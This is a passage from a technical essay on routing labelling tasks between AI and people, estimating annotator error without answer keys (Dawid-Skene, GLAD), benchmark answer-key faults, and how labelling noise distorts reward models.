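In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky chose a routing rule and then tested it with new participants. They used 41,969 true-or-false statements based on Wikipedia. GPT-4o, without web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the economists adjusted these probabilities to match how often such statements were true.

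In the first experiment, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements after seeing the AI's probability. They could search the web and received a bonus for each correct answer. They were right 62% of the time when the AI's probability was 0.5, which gives no reason to prefer either verdict. They would have done better by following the AI when it was confident.

Based on these results, the economists proposed that the AI label statements to which it gave a probability of at most 0.39 or at least 0.68, and that people label the rest without seeing the AI's probabilities. The economists predicted that this would give 74.8% accuracy. In the second experiment, with different participants, it gave 74.7%, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone and 68.9% for people labelling everything without AI help. Showing people the AI's probability for the uncertain statements made no significant difference.

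Premise 2 received only partial support. Without help, people were right on 64% of the statements in the AI's uncertain range, about five points below their overall accuracy. They did worse, at 61%, on statements the AI rated as probably false, and reached 74% on those it rated as probably true. One possible reason is that participants knew that about two thirds of the statements were true, and so needed strong evidence to call one false. The AI's uncertainty was a poor guide to which statements people found hardest.

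The benefit of routing may also shrink as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues combined their measurements of human accuracy with new probabilities from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web access, Sol classified 86.4% of statements correctly. The best policy, which shows people the AI's probability, would still send them 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. But its estimated gain over the AI alone fell from 2.3 points to 0.4, because people were only slightly better than Sol on most of the delegated statements.

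This estimate assumes that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. It also relies on the reference labels, and errors in those labels are a serious problem when the AI makes few mistakes. The economists checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that the reference label was wrong or ambiguous in 12. Twenty cases are too few to estimate the proportion precisely, but much of Sol's remaining disagreement with the labels may not reflect its ability.

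### Why the results differ

All three studies found that people were less accurate on the items the AI was uncertain about than they were overall. The studies differ on whether the AI's accuracy on those items fell below people's. This table gives the figures in percentage points, using majority votes for Jain and colleagues and Xu and colleagues. The AI's accuracy on uncertain statements in the MIT study, about 59%, is an estimate based on the study's published averages.

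| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Agarwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's lead over people on all items | 7.1 | 19.0 | 4.4 |
| Fall in AI accuracy on uncertain items | 27.2 | 31.2 | about 14 |
| Fall in human accuracy on uncertain items | 9.3 | 14.7 | about 5 |
| People's lead on uncertain items | 10.8 | −2.5 | about 5 |

The AI's accuracy fell further than people's on uncertain items in every study, so sending those items to people was better than sending random ones. In the mixed tasks, however, the AI started 19 points ahead and its accuracy fell only 16.5 points more than people's, so it was still more accurate than they were. Specialist annotators might have started closer to the AI, at least on the science questions.

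How far the AI's accuracy falls depends on the quality of its confidence. A router needs confidence to differ between right and wrong answers, and calibration alone doesn't ensure this. Confidence is calibrated when, for example, answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. An AI that is right on 69% of items and reports 69% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but the router can't use that confidence to choose which items to send. Recalibration can correct confidence that is too high throughout, but it doesn't help on tasks like the deception ones, where wrong answers receive the same confidence as right ones.

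People's accuracy falls further on the routed items if they struggle with the same items as the AI. Several statistical models of human-AI teams address such correlated errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a 2022 model by Steyvers and colleagues that combines human and AI confidence. The model gives conditions under which a person and an AI together outperform several people or several AIs. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds that AI advice adds less when it overlaps with what people already know.

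A simple version of the idea needs only the two error rates. If the AI errs at rate a and people err at rate h, the share of items on which the AI is wrong and people are right is:

a(1 − h) − ρ√(a(1 − a)h(1 − h))

The correlation between human and AI errors, ρ, is zero if the errors are unrelated and positive if they tend to fall on the same items. Replacing the AI's label with a human one corrects a mistake only on items that the AI gets wrong and the human gets right.

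In the mixed tasks, the AI's error rate (a) was 0.311 and the human error rate (h) was 0.501. If those errors had been unrelated, people would have been right on 15.5% of all items where the AI was wrong. Xu and colleagues found only 8.9%, which implies a correlation of about 0.29 between human and AI errors. Even a perfect router could therefore have raised accuracy by at most 8.9 points, to about 78%. Roughly half of the gap between 15.5% and 8.9% arises because some sources were harder than others for both people and the AI. If errors had been unrelated within each source, the figure would have been about 12%.

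The correlation was lower in the other two studies. At MIT, unaided human and AI assessments had a correlation of 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. These are correlations between probabilities rather than errors, but they suggest that people often used information that GPT-4o lacked.

In the DeepMind study, a separate group of people labelled the 280 routed sentences without help. Individually, they were right on 71.3% of the sentences the AI got right and 61.5% of the sentences it got wrong, which implies a correlation of only about 0.1 between human and AI errors. For every 100 routed sentences, replacing the AI's labels with one person's would correct about 24 mistakes and introduce about 17 new ones.

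On the low-confidence items in the mixed tasks, the equivalent figures were 43.5% and 19.3%. For every 100 items, one person's answers would correct 12 mistakes and introduce 21.

The number of possible answers explains part of this contrast. A person who guesses has a 50% chance of correcting an AI that wrongly calls a sentence accurate, but almost no chance of correcting a wrong answer to an open question. Preference pairs without ties also have two possible labels, so they resemble fact-checking in this respect, at least when annotators guess and are not misled by a well-presented wrong answer.

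### Questions chosen because AI failed them

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of 2,500 academic questions written by specialists, is an extreme example of selecting items by difficulty for AI. Its organisers tested proposed questions on leading AI models and kept those the models failed. The filter was meant to make the exam hard, but it also favoured questions with wrong reference answers, because a model that answered such a question correctly appeared to fail.

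Suppose 5% of the questions proposed for an exam have a wrong reference answer. The models answer 80% of the sound questions correctly, but match the wrong reference answer on only 2% of the faulty ones. A filter that keeps only the questions where the models' answers differ from the reference then keeps 20% of the sound questions and 98% of the faulty ones, so about 20% of the questions in the finished exam have a wrong reference answer.

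Later audits found many faults. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had specialists check every question, answer and worked solution, with AI models providing additional answers for comparison. They accepted 668 items as published, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the formatting or the worked solution, so the share of wrong answers is lower than the nearly three quarters of items that were revised or left uncertain. Among items that failed the first check, the auditors judged 37% of the answers invalid in mathematics and 38% in biology and medicine.

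Two narrower audits better estimate how many answers were wrong. Zhai and colleagues cite a July 2025 audit by FutureHouse, a research organisation, that found about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions its researchers examined closely had an incorrect or physically impossible answer. For another question, about metal fatigue, the answer depended on which of two standard values the solver assumed, and the benchmark accepted only one.

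When Zhai and colleagues corrected the questions or answers, AI scores on the revised items rose sharply, with GPT-5.2 going from 14% to 52%. Many of its apparent mistakes had been faults in the exam. Some of the increase may have come from the audit itself, because the auditors consulted AI answers when deciding which items needed revision. Human specialists made the final decisions, but a plausible AI answer could still have influenced them.

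Even the corrections can be debatable. One item was about a technique in which a small AI model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. The question was how often the draft would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than always, because computer chips round numbers differently in the two steps. The auditors changed it to always, which is correct in theory, but an engineer could reasonably defend the original.

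*Humanity's Last Exam* is only partly analogous to routing, because its specialists wrote the answers before the filter selected the questions, whereas a router normally selects items before people label them. It more closely resembles designs such as RLTHF, which identify labels that conflict with a reward model's scores. In these conflicts, the existing label may well be wrong, and sending the item to another person helps only if that person can tell whether it is.

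Wrong reference answers can also distort the measured correlation between human and AI errors. If the reference is wrong, a person and an AI that both give the right answer are both marked wrong. About 9% of the test items used by Xu and colleagues came from *Humanity's Last Exam*, so some of the overlap they found between human and AI errors may come from items that both answered correctly.

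## Estimating annotator error without an answer key

All the accuracy figures in the fact-checking and exam-question studies came from comparing labels with reference labels. Developers rarely have reference labels for the uncertain items they pay people to label. Statistical methods can partly make up for this by inferring each annotator's error rate from the pattern of agreement among several annotators. These methods work best when people label a broad mix of items, but a router sends people only the hardest ones.

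### The Dawid-Skene model

The standard method comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to know how often doctors make mistakes when they record a patient's history, even when nobody knows the patient's true answer. Theirs is a latent-class annotator model, meaning that it treats the correct label as unobserved and infers it together with the error rates. It has two sets of unknowns:

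- **Prevalence:** π(k) is the share of items whose correct label is k.
- **Confusion matrices:** θ_j(k, l) is the probability that annotator j gives the label l to an item whose correct label is k.

Each annotator has a separate confusion matrix because people can be good at one half of a task and bad at the other. For example, a fact-checker might pass 95% of accurate sentences but catch only 60% of inaccurate ones.

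The model also assumes that annotators err independently given the correct label. If a sentence is inaccurate, knowing that one annotator missed the mistake tells you nothing about whether the next one will. Under this assumption the probabilities multiply, as Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, set out:

P(labels on item i) = Σ_k π(k) × Π_j θ_j(k, y_ij)

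Here y_ij is the label annotator j gave to item i. The likelihood of the dataset is the product of these probabilities over all items.

The same quantities give the probability of each possible correct label. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through a case in which two annotators choose label 1 and a third chooses label 2:

| | If the correct label is 1 | If the correct label is 2 |
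|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Annotator 1 chooses label 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Annotator 2 chooses label 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Annotator 3 chooses label 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.00975 | 0.0768 |

Dividing the first product by the sum of the two gives label 1 a probability of only 11%, although it won the vote. The probability is low because label 1 is rare, the first two annotators often choose it by mistake, and the third seldom misses it.

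### The EM algorithm

In that example the confusion matrices were known. Usually they are not, and the problem looks circular: a developer who knew the correct labels could count each annotator's errors, and one who knew the error rates could work out the labels. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm starts with a guess, often the vote shares, and alternates between the two calculations:

1. **E-step:** Using the current prevalence and confusion matrices, calculate the probability q_i(k) that item i has the correct label k, as in the table above.
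2. **M-step:** Treat those probabilities as fractional counts and re-estimate everything else. The new π(k) is the average of q_i(k) over all items. The new θ_j(k, l) is the sum of q_i(k) over the items that annotator j labelled l, divided by the sum of q_i(k) over all the items that annotator j labelled.

Suppose two people chose A for an item and one chose B. The item starts with a two-thirds probability of being A, so the dissenter's vote counts as two thirds of an error. Annotators who frequently dissent end up with high error rates, and their votes count for less in the next E-step. The rounds continue until the estimates stop changing.

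No round of EM can lower the likelihood, which is why Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure". But EM may stop at a local optimum, and *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) notes that the quality of its solutions is hard to characterise in general. EM also tends to produce error rates of exactly zero or one, as it did in the 1979 paper. It's implausible that a doctor could never make a certain mistake, so the software by Pullin and colleagues adds a mild prior, roughly equivalent to having already seen each annotator label eight items of each class with 60% accuracy.

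### How many annotators it takes

A model is identifiable if only one set of values for its unknowns could produce the observed frequencies of labels. If it isn't identifiable, even unlimited data can't determine the annotators' error rates. According to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021), when the Dawid-Skene model was published, nobody understood under what conditions it was identifiable.

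Two annotators are too few to estimate error rates when there are two labels. Their answers can combine in four ways, but only three of the four frequencies are independent because they must sum to one. The model has five unknowns, namely the prevalence and two error rates per annotator. A third annotator brings both counts to seven, and *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives explicit formulas for that case.

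A simpler version of the model, which *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) calls the one-coin model, shows how the third annotator helps. Each annotator j has a single accuracy p_j for both labels. If annotators 1 and 2 agree on a share A₁₂ of items, then:

2A₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Three annotators form three pairs, which give three such equations for three unknowns. The solution for the first annotator is:

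(2p₁ − 1)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1)

If the pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of items, the three accuracies could be 90%, 80% and 70%, or they could be 10%, 20% and 30%. Both solutions fit because reversing every annotator's labels leaves agreement unchanged. Researchers have to assume that annotators do better than chance to rule out the second solution.

Two annotators can be enough to estimate error rates if a researcher finds two groups of items that differ in prevalence but on which each annotator has the same error rates. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) describes an attempt to apply this idea to criminal trials. The annotators were the judge and the jury in 411 American trials from the 1950s, and the two groups were burglary and car theft. The estimated rate at which judges would convict the innocent was zero, with a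 standard error of 40 percentage points. The method would not apply to routed and unrouted items, because people's error rates differ between those two groups.

### What happens when difficulty varies

Annotators who work separately can still violate the independence assumption, because a hard item makes all of them more likely to err. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) explains that independence holds only if errors come from pure mistakes or inattention and are unrelated to the content of the text. That condition is unlikely to hold for items that a router selected because they are confusing. Passonneau and Carpenter report that annotators marking names in one text dataset tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names, so they agreed on their errors more than chance would predict.

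Suppose two equally good annotators label a dataset with two balanced classes, where half the items are easy and half are hard. Each annotator labels 95% of easy items and 60% of hard ones correctly, and their errors are independent within each half.

They agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of easy items and 0.60² + 0.40² = 52% of hard ones, so they agree on 71.25% overall. A researcher who ignores difficulty assumes a single accuracy p and solves A = p² + (1 − p)², which gives:

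p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

| Items | Agreement | Accuracy inferred from agreement | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy only | 90.5% | 95% | 95% |
| Hard only | 52% | 60% | 60% |
| Both together | 71.25% | 82.6% | 77.5% |

The formula is right for each half but overstates accuracy on the mixture by five points. When one annotator errs, the other errs 36% of the time, compared with 22.5% overall, and the researcher counts their shared errors as evidence that both were right. The formula uses the root mean square of 2p − 1 across items in place of the average. The root mean square is never smaller than the average, so variation in difficulty always makes these annotators look more accurate than they are.

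The five-point error becomes much larger if a developer applies the estimate to routed items. The developer would expect people to mislabel about 17% of items, based on the mixed dataset, but people mislabel 40% when the router sends them only hard items. If the AI errs on 30% of those items, the developer would expect human labels to nearly halve the error rate, when they would actually raise it by a third.

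Adding a third annotator of the same quality would not reveal the problem. When three people choose between two labels, at least two must agree, so the share of unanimous items is always (3A − 1)/2, or 56.9% here, whether or not difficulty varies. The difference shows with four annotators, who split two against two on 18.0% of items, compared with the 12.4% expected if accuracy were 82.6% on every item.

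Studies with known answers have found that error is also underestimated in practice, often by a larger margin. Spencer reports two such studies. In one, 666 people took three tests for hearing impairment, and a more dependable diagnosis was also available. A latent-class model estimated that the first test gave a false alarm for 12.9% of people with normal hearing, but the true figure was 40.1%. In the other, researchers asked 954 University of Maryland graduates, in three differently worded questions, whether they had ever received a bad grade, then checked the registrar's records. The model estimated that 2.1% of those with a D or F denied it on the first question, but the true figure was 26.2%.

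Difficulty probably isn't the main cause in the Maryland study. Graduates who hid or forgot a bad grade on one question would naturally do the same on the next, so their answers agreed. Spencer builds on a 1988 result by Uebersax to explain why latent class models are optimistic about error rates. The models split the cases into the two groups that best account for the agreement, and under fairly general conditions the error rates measured against that split are no higher than the true ones. In Maryland the split may have been between people who would admit to a bad grade and people who would not.

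### Models that include difficulty

Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, introduced GLAD, short for Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties. It adds one number for each item:

P(annotator i labels item j correctly) = sigmoid(ability_i × easiness_j)

Easiness is always positive. As it approaches zero, everyone's accuracy approaches 50%. Ability can be any number, and an annotator with zero ability guesses. In the worked example, if both annotators have an ability of 1, the easy items have an easiness of 2.94 and the hard ones 0.41. An annotator with twice the ability would correctly label 99.7% of the easy items and 69% of the hard ones. Whitehill and colleagues also fit their model with EM, but the M-step needs a numerical search because no simple formula gives the best abilities and easiness values.

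A simulation in the GLAD paper tested whether modelling difficulty helps, using 50 simulated people labelling 1,000 images. Every labeller was perfect on the easy half of the images. On the hard half, good labellers were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. GLAD recovered the wrong label for 4.5% of images, compared with 8.4% for Dawid-Skene and 11.2% for a majority vote. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad labellers as 25 to 1, but this must be the wrong way round, since a majority vote with 48 good labellers would hardly ever be wrong. With two good labellers and 48 bad ones, it would be wrong on roughly a fifth of the hard images, or a tenth of all images, which is close to the published 11.2%. GLAD's advantage therefore comes from a setting where a few unidentified experts work alongside many labellers who are close to guessing on hard images.

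The tests on real images support GLAD less directly. In one, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged whether smiles in 160 photographs were genuine. GLAD's labels matched those of two certified experts on 78% of the photographs, compared with 72% for the majority vote. Whitehill and colleagues did not include Dawid-Skene in this comparison, so the gain may come entirely from weighting the better workers more heavily rather than from estimating difficulty.

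Other models estimate how much difficulty varies across items without estimating each item's difficulty. They give every item a random effect, an unobserved quantity that raises or lowers all annotators' error rates on that item together. Spencer describes a 1996 version in which these effects follow a normal distribution. This approach suits datasets with too few labels per item to estimate a single item's difficulty reliably.

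Zhang and Martinez (2025) tested a model of this kind on AI raters in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*. Seven language models judged whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer, ten times per item under each of three sets of instructions. Across 250 items, this produced 52,500 judgements that the researchers could check against human labels. They compared two latent-class models, one in which repeated judgements of an item are independent and one in which the chance of a "yes" varies from item to item. They tested both on 42 combinations of language model, instructions and item set (easier or harder). The independence model underestimated the total error rate in all 42, and its 95% intervals for the rate of false acceptance never contained the true value. On the easier set, the intervals from the model with item effects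 contained the true value 90% of the time.

Ten judgements by one AI share all of that AI's misconceptions, so the correlation was much stronger than it would be among ten different people. It was between 0.50 and 0.93 on the easier set. The correlation in the worked example is about 0.18, which was still enough to overstate accuracy by five points.

Item effects also make a model harder to identify. Zhang and Martinez prove that when the strength of the correlation is unknown, at least four ratings per item are necessary. Four can still leave two possible answers, but five are enough in almost every case. The answer also depends on the form the researcher assumes for the correlation, as Albert and Dodd (2004) warned medical statisticians in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*.

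The most general of these models is by Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*. It subtracts difficulty from ability, where GLAD multiplies ability by easiness:

P(correct) = g + (1 − g) × sigmoid(d × (ability − difficulty))

The item's discrimination, d, measures how sharply the item separates strong annotators from weak ones, and g is the chance of labelling it correctly by guessing. Each annotator has one ability for positive items and another for negative ones, as in Dawid-Skene. Han and colleagues recommend a single ability for choices between options with no natural order, such as two brands. The same reasoning applies to preference pairs when the developer randomises the order of the two answers.

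Han and colleagues fitted versions of the model to two datasets. In one, five dentists judged about 4,000 X-rays for tooth decay. In the other, nearly 200 Mechanical Turk workers judged whether one sentence implied another, for roughly 3,000 pairs. The version with difficulty and discrimination but no guessing predicted held-out ratings best in both. Dawid-Skene reproduced the spread of votes poorly, predicting too many items with a middling number of positive votes. On the X-rays, versions that gave each dentist only one ability did substantially worse than those with two, even when they included difficulty.

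These tests show that difficulty varies and that annotators' votes reflect it. They don't show that the estimated error rates are correct, because Han and colleagues compared the models with the votes and not with the true state of the teeth. A model can fit the votes well and still give wrong error rates. *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research* (van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues) found that tests of fit don't reliably detect dependent errors.

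### What routing does to the estimates

A model that accounts for item difficulty learns about hard items partly by comparing them with easy ones. A router removes that comparison because it sends people no easy items. The developer can still estimate human accuracy from the hard items alone, and the simple formula gives the right answer in the worked example, but the estimate becomes extremely sensitive to chance.

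When accuracy is inferred from the measured agreement rate A, a small error in A is multiplied by 1 / (2√(2A − 1)). The multiplier is about 0.6 on easy items, where annotators agree 90.5% of the time, and 2.5 on hard items, where they agree 52% of the time. Estimating accuracy with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points takes about 40 easy items or about 2,500 hard ones, with two labels per item. If the developer has only 200 hard items, there is about a one-in-four chance that the annotators will agree on fewer than half of them, in which case the formula has no solution.

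Using the AI's own label as a cheap third annotator adds little on routed items, although Whitehill and colleagues allow automatic classifiers among their labellers. If all three annotators are right 60% of the time, each factor in the three-annotator formula is 0.04, so a one-point error in a single measured agreement changes that factor by half. The AI's errors may also coincide with people's, as they did in the mixed-task study by Xu and colleagues.

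Good and bad annotators are also hard to tell apart. A developer could compare the GLAD annotators with abilities of 1 and 2 by how often each agrees with a third person whose ability is 1. On easy items, the abler annotator would agree 4.3 percentage points more often. On hard items, the difference would be only 1.8 points because the third person is close to guessing, even though the true gap in accuracy is larger there (nine points against five). For the difference to reach twice its standard error, all three would have to label about 110 easy items or 5,400 hard ones. Few annotators label that many. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, participants contributed about 22 ratings each.

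Ability and difficulty can also be confounded. In GLAD, doubling every ability and halving every easiness leaves the predicted accuracies unchanged, and so does adding the same constant to every ability and difficulty in the model by Han and colleagues. The estimates therefore depend on prior assumptions about typical values, which may not suit routed items. GLAD's default priors imply that a typical annotator gets a typical item right about 94% of the time. When labels from a hard-only pool don't fit that rate, the fitting procedure can lower the abilities, the easiness values or both. A developer who mistakes low ability estimates for carelessness might dismiss good annotators.

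The confounding gets worse when annotators label different items. If one person is right on 95% of an easy batch and another on 60% of a hard batch, their labels don't show whether the annotators differ in ability or the batches differ only in difficulty. *An Active Learning Approach for Jointly Estimating Worker Performance and Annotation Reliability* (Zhao, Zhang and Sukthankar, 2018) describes a related problem with combining GLAD and a rule that sends the most uncertain item to the annotator with the highest estimated ability. Under that rule, the other annotators may never get another chance to show their ability. The rule still worked well in the paper's simulation, reaching nearly 100% accuracy with about 3,300 labels. But the simulation began by collecting two labels from randomly chosen annotators for each of the 750 items, 500 of which were easy. A router that withholds easy items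 from people would not collect those initial labels on the easy items.

### Adding known and easy items

A developer can fix some of this by giving all the annotators a shared set of extra items. Easy items are useful even without reference labels, because competent annotators agree on nearly all of them. An annotator who often disagrees with the others is probably careless. And because everyone labels the same items, the developer can compare annotators whose other work doesn't overlap.

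However, we can't tell from easy items how far an annotator's accuracy falls on hard ones. An annotator who is right on 95% of easy items might be right on 60% or 80% of hard ones. GLAD uses a single ability parameter per annotator for both, but someone who labels simple sentences carefully may not know enough to label an item about metal fatigue.

The developer needs some hard items with trusted labels. About 380 of them would measure an accuracy of 60% with a standard error of 2.5 points. Without trusted labels, the same precision would take 2,500 items, each labelled twice. Items with trusted labels also rule out the mirror-image solution. Zhang and Martinez prove that with a labelled subset, two ratings per item are enough to identify their model, even if the rater is usually wrong. Their proof requires the subset to be chosen without regard to the correct labels or the ratings, so a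 developer who includes only the hard items that experts found straightforward would overestimate annotator accuracy.

Researchers include known items in several ways. Whitehill and colleagues "clamp" them, setting the probability of the known label close to one throughout the fitting. *VGGSounder* (2025), a project that labels what can be seen and heard in videos, fixes the labels of a trusted subset in the same way and uses that subset to set each annotator's initial confusion matrix. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies Dawid-Skene to only two annotators, both AI models, and uses 400 human labels to set the starting values. Labels from two annotators alone can't identify the Dawid-Skene model's parameters, so the results depend on those starting values and on the study's prior assumption that the AIs are usually right.

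As in the fact-checking study, the trusted labels may be wrong. These errors do the most harm when the annotators' labels are wrong for the same reason.

### Errors that everyone shares

No model of this kind can detect an error that all the annotators share. Suppose they label 100 items. Each annotator is right 95% of the time on 90 of them, but a common misconception leads each to choose the wrong answer 95% of the time on the other ten. The pattern of votes is identical to the one that 100 easy items would produce. Every model described here would estimate accuracy at 95%, when it is 86%, and would assign high confidence to ten wrong labels.

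Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, proves a similar result for numerical scores. The method uses at least two judges and two sets of reference scores to estimate how far the references share the judges' errors. But an error that affects every judge and every reference equally can't be distinguished from true quality. The method also assumes that the judges' errors have only one common source. Sunkavalli tested this assumption on a panel of human raters and a panel of AI models from six providers, and it failed for both.

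GLAD also cannot represent an item on which able annotators are usually wrong. Because easiness is always positive, anyone with positive ability has an accuracy above 50% on every item, and only someone with negative ability can fall below 50%, in which case they do so on every item. Suppose 70% of annotators choose the flawed proof because of its neat layout. If the annotators are about equally able, GLAD will treat the flawed proof as the better answer and the pair as a moderately hard item that 70% of people got right.

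Han and colleagues' model can represent the pair correctly, because subtracting a large enough difficulty from ability takes accuracy below 50%. It may still select the wrong proof, because a 70 to 30 split could arise whichever proof is valid, and a model that assumes annotators are generally competent will usually select the majority's choice. But if three mathematicians choose the valid proof and seven other annotators choose the neat one, either model can select the valid proof, provided that earlier items have already revealed the mathematicians' greater ability. If the pool contains no mathematicians, the developer can find the error only with evidence from outside the pool, such as a specialist's check of a random sample of routed items.

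## What labelling errors do to a reward model

According to Premise 4, errors in the routed labels cancel much of the benefit of asking people. Whether they do depends on the pattern of the errors as well as their number. A reward model can learn the right scores when 38% of the labels favour the worse answer, but it can also learn a wrong ranking when 41% do.

### Uniform noise shrinks the margins

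Suppose a person's verdict follows the Bradley-Terry formula, and something unrelated to the item, such as a slip of the mouse, then reverses it with probability e. If p = sigmoid(margin) is the probability that the verdict favours A, then:

P(label favours A) = (1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e) × p

With enough labels, the log-loss makes the reward model match this probability instead of p. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derive the resulting distortion (they are a different team from the one behind HelpSteer3-Preference). With e = 0.2:

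| True margin | Probability without flips | Probability with flips | Learned margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 1.36 |

Labelling errors shrink every reward margin the model learns, but no margin changes sign while the error rate e is below one half. Large margins shrink the most because no learned margin can exceed log((1 − e)/e), which is 1.39 when e = 0.2.

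The shrinkage affects reinforcement learning but not rejection sampling, where only the order of the scores matters. In the ideal solution, reinforcement learning multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by a factor proportional to exp(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from that model. With β = 1, an answer whose true score is 2 higher than its rival's should gain a factor of 7.4 over it, but with the learned margin of 0.99 it gains only 2.7. The developer can lower β to compensate, but no single value restores all the margins if they have shrunk by different proportions.

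Noise also makes small margins harder to detect. It multiplies the gap between the preference probability and one half by 1 − 2e, so the number of labels needed rises by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 2.8 at e = 0.2 and 25 at e = 0.4.

### Disagreement on close pairs is information

The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 38 people in 100 will pick the worse answer when the true margin is 0.5. If they do, the reward model learns the correct margin. A developer who switched those 38 labels to the better answer would make the data worse, because 100 unanimous labels would push the model to treat a slightly better answer as far better.

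In one experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the researchers drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless labels even without any corruption. The scaling trend found with noiseless labels persisted, though the fit was slightly looser. The paper's theory predicts the same trend for noisy labels, but only with more comparisons.

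Published noise rates are therefore hard to interpret. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 38.97% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's large dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies, are noisy. Simulated annotators who followed the formula exactly came close to that rate, so the estimate alone doesn't show that the dataset would mislead a reward model.

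If the router picks pairs with a true margin of 0.2, the formula predicts that 45% of the labels will favour the worse answer. Each label is weak evidence of which answer is better, but together the labels correctly show that the answers are close in quality.

### Errors that the margin doesn't explain

Labelling errors start to harm a reward model when annotators make more of them than the margin implies. For example, if a valid proof is better than a flawed one by a margin of 2, the formula predicts 12% errors. If annotators who can't follow the algebra make 35% errors, the reward model learns a margin of 0.62 instead of 2.

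Errors like these can change what the model rewards, even if most people label every pair correctly. Suppose a proof deserves 2 points for validity plus 1 for a friendly tone, and each labelled pair differs in only one of these. Annotators make extra errors only on validity, so the model learns to give 0.62 points for validity and 1 for tone. It then scores a valid but curt proof 0.38 points below a flawed but friendly one, when the valid proof should score 1 point higher.

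Another problem is treating a divided verdict as certain. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that standard training treats a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote. If the target were the vote share of 0.6, training would settle at a margin of 0.41, but when the target is the majority verdict, a larger margin always lowers the loss on that pair.

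Similar pairs with opposite verdicts partly offset each other, but not enough for the model to recover the true margin. If five people each pick the better answer 60% of the time, their majority picks it 68% of the time, and the learned margin is 0.77. A model that sees the same pairs repeatedly may also memorise individual verdicts, which could be one reason why Nemotron-Cascade reports the best results from a single pass through its data.

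### How a shared habit reverses the order

Suppose annotators compare pairs of answers with a true margin of 0.5. Seventy per cent of the annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, and the other 30% can't tell which answer is better and choose the longer one.

| | Better answer is longer | Better answer is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of picking the better answer | 0.74 | 0.44 |
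| Learned margin | 1.02 | −0.26 |

When the better answer is shorter, only 44% of annotators pick it (70% of 62%). Because this is less than half, the reward model learns to score the worse answer higher.

If the two kinds of pair are equally common, 41% of the labels are wrong, which is less than four percentage points above what the formula predicts without the habit. But a reward model can fit both groups exactly by giving an answer 0.38 points for being better and 0.64 for being longer. A language model trained on those scores would learn that padding an answer raises its score more than improving it does. Someone checking overall accuracy could easily miss this, which is a good reason to use the length-controlled evaluation that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends.

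Close pairs are more vulnerable to this kind of error. At a margin of 0.5, the order reverses once about 20% of annotators choose by length, whereas at a margin of 2 it takes 43%. A router that selects small margins therefore sends people the pairs that a modest shared habit can reverse, although reversing a close pair may do less harm.

In some real datasets, more than half the labels contradict the task's built-in reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) examined two datasets of human preferences about a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen and found contradiction rates of 60% and 55%. The paper treats the contradictions as noise and attributes its method's limited performance on these tasks to them. The annotators may instead have judged something the built-in reward leaves out, but either way a model trained on the labels would tend to learn a different ranking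 from the one the researchers wanted.

### When the order survives

Sun, Shen and Ton argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, because any increasing transformation of the true scores selects the same best answer. They assume that an annotator's accuracy depends only on the gap between the two answers' true scores, rises with that gap, and never falls below 50%. The Bradley-Terry formula is a special case of this assumption.

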